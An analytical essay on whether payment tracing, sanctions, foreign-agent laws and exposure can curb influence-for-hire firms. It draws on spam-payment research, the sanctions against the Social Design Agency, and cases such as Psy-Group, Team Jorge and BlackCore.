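When a platform removes a network of fake accounts, the client who ordered the campaign can order another. Payment records may identify that client, and court action or sanctions may make ordering again riskier. Most of these measures were designed to counter fraud, spyware or hostile states, and some suit hired influence better than others.

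### From the client to the firm, and on to its suppliers

A client usually pays a firm in a few large transfers, under a contract that looks like ordinary consulting. The banks on both sides can see the names, the sum and the stated purpose, but they can't tell from an invoice for "strategic advice" whether the work includes fake accounts.

The stated purpose of a payment may also be false. Concord described its payments to Project Lakhta as software support. American prosecutors allege that RT's $9.7 million reached Tenet Media through foreign shell companies and that notes on some transfers mentioned electronics. They also allege that the money made up nearly 90% of the company's deposits. Tenet made videos, so a bank might have questioned the references to electronics and the company's reliance on foreign money.

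An intermediary can put more distance between client and firm. Israel hired Clock Tower X through the public relations group Havas, and the public knows this because Clock Tower X filed its contract. Covert contracts tend to become public through insiders. In June 2024 The Verge, citing The New York Times, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had set aside around $2 million for a campaign that used hundreds of fake accounts to target American lawmakers. The Times relied on internal documents and people involved in the campaign. The ministry denied involvement.

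The firm then spends the money in many smaller payments. In Angola, prosecutors say Russian defendants paid local journalists and experts more than $24,000 for pro-Russian and anti-government material, according to Defence24's *Russian influence operation exposed in Angola*. The defendants said they were planning a cultural centre and denied any link to the Russian state.

| Payment | Who can see it | What can hide its purpose |
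|---|---|---|
| Foreign or private client to firm | Banks on both sides, tax authorities | Consulting invoices, shell companies, agencies in between |
| State to a contractor at home | That state and its banks | Foreign authorities depend on leaks |
| Firm to advertising platform | The platform and the card issuer | False advertiser names |
| Firm to web host or registrar | The host and its payment processor | Resellers and front companies |
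| Firm to influencer or news outlet | Banks, or the marketplace that arranged the job | Paid posts are a normal business |
| Firm to seller of accounts or engagement | Card networks, or anyone reading a cryptocurrency ledger | Wallets without names |
| Firm to AI company | The AI company and the card issuer | An open-weight model needs no payment |

Few of these observers see both the payment and the message it buys. Advertising platforms do, but when an X user accepts $100 for a post, the user's bank sees only the transfer and X sees only the post.

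Cryptocurrency payments leave some evidence too. Most ledgers are public, and an exchange that turns coins into ordinary money usually has to check its customer's identity. When the US Treasury sanctioned SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, in March 2024, it published two of his cryptocurrency addresses.

### What happened when spammers lost their banks

The best precedent for cutting off payments comes from junk email. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and traced the registrars and hosts behind the shops it advertised. They also placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software to find out which banks received the money.

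The researchers obtained payment details for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks among them. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam, though their share of the shops' revenue may differ. A spammer could replace a domain for about a dollar and rent a server for $30 a month. But a new account for taking card payments required days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no middleman who would supply one in under five days. They placed more orders over the next four months and found only one new bank.

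Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks would not necessarily end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

Companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting began to make undercover purchases, identify the account that took the money, and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank that held the account. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years. All but a few of the accounts named in complaints went out of use within 30 days. The researchers then recorded how the programme handled its next sale.

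| Next sale after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful sale | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but, across all products, barely changed the share who stopped selling. The exception was pirated software, where one manufacturer had gone after every programme and every replacement account. There, sales stopped after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 accounts that drew none. Those numbers are small, and the complaints were not assigned at random. The sellers' own messages are better evidence. One programme told its marketers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all the software programmes had shut.

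Even a successful move was expensive. Banks that served risky merchants commonly held back 10% of each merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days and could keep it if the merchant broke the rules. A shop taking $100,000 a month could therefore lose up to $60,000 along with its account.

The sellers adapted. Two programmes dropped the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their accounts. Another sold software through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this also kept out customers, and one marketer said only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how illicit payment processors later shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

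### Does hired influence depend on a few banks?

Payment controls, sanctions and exposure probably can't stop the sellers at the level of the firm. Psy-Group needed only one client, a hospital manager, to take in $230,000. A pharmacy that advertises through spam would need 2,300 Visa payments from strangers to take in as much, assuming a hypothetical $100 per order. A firm that sends a dozen invoices a year can use an ordinary business account at almost any bank. If its account is closed, it can wait a few weeks for a new one without losing its customers.

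Undercover buying is also harder when the seller charges more. Recorded Future hired two forum vendors for about $6,000, but a test purchase from Team Jorge would have cost millions at its asking price.

Payment controls also depend on someone having grounds for a complaint. Card networks had a rule against selling counterfeits, and manufacturers could prove that a shop had broken it. No similar rule forbids political consulting. The newspapers whose sites SDA copied could complain of trademark infringement, but the fake sites take no payments from readers, so there is no merchant account to close.

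Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* reports that the researchers also proposed blocking payments from the buyer's side. Most of the spammers' customers had American cards, so American rules could have stopped them from paying a known spammer's bank. Buyers of influence operations are not concentrated in one country in this way.

The comparison with spam works better further down the chain. Sellers of phone verifications and bulk likes have many customers who each spend small sums, and they need a convenient way to take payment. A few large vendors also dominate phone verification. Test purchases cost a few euros, and researchers who already make them could record which processor takes each payment. If the same few processors keep appearing, complaints could interrupt many sellers at once.

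American regulators already go after payment companies in fraud cases. Ferguson and Meador, of the Federal Trade Commission, describe more than two decades of actions against processors that served dishonest merchants.

Cryptocurrency is the main obstacle to payment controls. McCoy and colleagues found that software sellers who turned to Bitcoin or PayPal did badly, but they were selling to ordinary shoppers. Someone who buys fake accounts by the thousand will put up with a less familiar way to pay.

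### Three years of sanctions on the Social Design Agency

The EU first sanctioned SDA in July 2023, over the war in Ukraine. The US Treasury sanctioned it in March 2024, and Britain in October 2024. In May 2026 Britain also sanctioned 49 people who it said worked there.

On 16 November 2026 the EU listed SDA again, with 24 of its staff and six pro-Kremlin media figures. The 24 include caricaturists, media monitors, a system administrator and Andrey Perla, whom the EU calls the firm's "chief ideologue" (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). Britain had already sanctioned 22 of them. At least 27 people on Britain's May list are missing from the EU's November decision, so the allies could still do more by copying each other's lists.

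*Russian hybrid threats*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that every listing freezes the target's assets in the EU and forbids EU citizens and companies to provide the target with money or other resources. Listed individuals are also barred from entering the EU. A cartoonist in Moscow who earns roubles and has no European bank account loses little except the chance to travel. Losing that chance may matter more to the former diplomats and MGIMO students who write for the campaign, some of whom presumably hoped for a career abroad. Sanctions on individuals also remain in force when their company changes its name.

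The November decision moved SDA into a second legal regime, which the Council of the EU created in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) to counter Russian operations against the EU itself. Martin explains that this regime would also let the EU ban transactions involving physical infrastructure such as servers and network equipment. The EU has not yet used that power against SDA. Hetzner's defence in 2024 was that its customer was not under sanctions, but that defence would fail against a ban on a particular machine, which would apply no matter who rented it. SDA could still rent a different machine.

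No public study measures SDA's output before and after each listing, but the firm clearly kept working. It continued to buy Facebook advertisements after the first EU listing. The Insider (2026) reports that SDA was also active in Armenia before the June 2026 election and in Israel, where it set up fake expert organisations and where its internal documents helped link participants to journalists, rabbis and members of parliament. The campaign's unexplained pause in early 2026 didn't follow any of these listings.

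Sanctions may still have raised SDA's costs, because it had to buy Western services through fronts and perhaps pay more for them. The prices it paid for servers and advertising accounts before and after July 2023 would be better evidence than the number of posts, because the Russian state can keep output steady by paying more. The November listings are less than three weeks old, so it is too early to judge their effect.

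Russia has other contractors. Africa Defense Forum's *Russia Targets Africa With Retooled Information Operations* (2025) quotes the research group All Eyes on Wagner, which found that private companies took on a central role in Russian influence work after Yevgeny Prigozhin's death in 2023. The EU has started to sanction some of those who run and fund such work. In June 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) sanctioned the director of the public relations agency Limitless. Two months earlier the EU had sanctioned Pravfond, a Russian foundation that Martin says financed a journalist's Telegram channels in the Baltic states. Sanctioning a funder can affect several channels at once if the money has to cross a border.

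### What became of the exposed firms

Psy-Group closed in 2018, while American investigators were looking into its work. The New York Times described the firm's plans for the Trump campaign only after it had shut, so that article did not cause the closure. In 2023 the journalism group Forbidden Stories reported that Psy-Group's former chief executive was running another Israeli influence company, Percepto International, so the firm's expertise had stayed in the business after it closed.

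When Facebook banned Archimedes in 2019, it also sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. CTech reports that Meta did the same to STOIC in 2024. Such a letter is a warning that Meta may sue, but it doesn't stop the firm from working on other platforms, make it return its fee or penalise the client.

Team Jorge is harder to track because it was never a conventional company. The 2023 investigation named Tal Hanan, who had used an alias with clients. It also hurt at least one outlet in the supply chain, the French channel BFM TV, which dismissed a presenter over items he had broadcast without his editors' approval. No equivalent public record shows what happened to the group's other staff or its clients, so they may not have stopped.

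Angola shows how demand can survive the loss of a supplier. In August 2022 Meta removed 259 Facebook profiles, 107 Instagram accounts, 42 pages and nine groups that it tied to Mind Force, the Israeli firm whose employee had named the Angolan government as a client. By January 2026, if the Citizen Lab is right, BlackCore was training Angolan government employees. The two firms may have served different offices. But closing BlackCore would not remove any skills those employees gained from its 14 weeks of lessons, and a buyer whose staff can run fake accounts no longer needs to hire a firm.

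BlackCore could disappear quickly because it was apparently never a registered company. Viginum reports that its website and the domains hosting its tools vanished after the press reports of May 2026. Iron Mind is a Swedish-registered software company whose name appeared in the web address of one persona tool. Its sites were still online in June, but the press had not mentioned them. Viginum doesn't show that Iron Mind ran any campaign, and a software company may not control what its customers do.

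The blogger at flyingpenguin argues that this division protects the business, because the fake accounts and websites that break rules are disposable, while the registered companies make legal software. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the toolmakers and the operators work together, which Viginum could not establish.

### Laws for sellers and clients

Foreign-agent laws punish people for concealing work on behalf of foreign interests, not for the persuasion itself. The US has the Foreign Agents Registration Act, and Britain has run a similar scheme since July 2025, with stricter rules for work on behalf of Russia or Iran. Prosecutors can bring charges under these laws without proving that a post was false or changed a vote. They can also charge the people a firm hires, as in the case against the RT employees.

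The weakness of these foreign-agent laws is enforcement. In February 2025 the US attorney general limited criminal charges under the American law to conduct similar to traditional espionage, which few marketing contracts resemble. Neither law helps when a candidate hires a domestic firm to attack a local rival. Governments can also abuse such laws. Russia has declared Meduza and The Insider, which have exposed its influence operations, to be foreign agents.

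The EU's rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, come closer to tracing who pays. A paid political message must carry a label that identifies its sponsor, and the companies that prepare or publish it must keep records of who paid and how much. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such messages in the three months before a vote. Comments posted by a hired network probably count as political advertising, but the rules rely on the firm running the network to declare them. Meta and Google chose to stop selling political advertisements in the EU, so a covert operator now has to disguise its advertisements as something else, as SDA was already doing.

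Governments could also apply export controls to influence tools, as they do to spyware. About 40 countries agreed in 2013 to control exports of software for breaking into devices. An equivalent rule for influence tools would be difficult to write, because a program that schedules posts for 1,600 personas differs little from one that does so for 1,600 shops. Restricting named companies is easier. In November 2021 the US government put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on a trade blacklist, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The same step could cut an influence firm off from American cloud services and AI models, but only if the firm buys under a stable name, and BlackCore had no registered name to list.

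### When nobody can name the client

Sanctions for information manipulation usually require attributing the activity to a state. The EU's regime covers actions by the Russian government, and Agence Europe's *EU Council extends scope of sanctions regime to cover hybrid activities* describes similar powers over actions "attributable to Belarus". Neither fits the campaign against the three French candidates. The evidence there points to a private company in Israel, and the client, if there was one, is unknown.

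The French think tank IRIS (2026) notes that Viginum works from open sources and so cannot trace a campaign to whoever ordered it. Public data can link two accounts that share a profile picture, but it doesn't include bank records.

Prosecutors can ask for payment records, and the French operation made many payments. Someone paid a press-release service and several freelancers, bought domains and web hosting, and presumably paid for the advertisements in La Dépêche du Midi. *BlackCore* (Guiton and Benjakob, 2026) also describes the remains of a donations site for the fake Palestinian charity. If the site took any donations, a payment company should know where the money went. Each of these records might lead to a person behind the operation, or only to a freelancer or a prepaid card. They are more likely to identify the operator than the client, because the client's payment would appear in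 the operator's own accounts.

Those accounts are probably abroad. L'Orient Today reports that France asked Israel to help find out who was behind the campaign, and that the Israeli embassy was waiting for details from the French investigation before Israel carried out its own. Until one of the two governments obtains the operator's bank records, the client faces no penalty.

### Payments as a chokepoint

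Payments to the firm are a poor chokepoint because there are thousands of banks, a consulting company can replace a lost bank account in weeks, and a business with three clients can survive a missed month of invoices. Payments to its cheap suppliers may be more concentrated, but the firm can keep a stock of fake accounts for shortages.

The case for following the money anyway is that it reaches the buyer most directly. A politician can lose office over a bank record, whereas a platform ban disrupts only part of one campaign. This threat is most credible against domestic clients, who use local banks, must declare their campaign spending and can lose a court case at home. Seizing a firm's financial records could also expose all its clients at once, including those whose campaigns nobody had noticed.

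Sanctions and the threat of prosecution do almost nothing to deter a government that hires its own country's firms. The Kremlin can pay SDA in roubles through Russian banks, and it doesn't have to fear a Russian prosecutor. Western authorities can reach only what SDA buys abroad, which is a small part of its budget if most of the money goes on staff in Moscow. Firms such as Team Jorge are more vulnerable, because their clients' money has to cross borders and their staff want to travel. Sanctions on named people would probably hurt them more than they hurt SDA, but the best-documented sanctions on an influence-for-hire firm are those on SDA.
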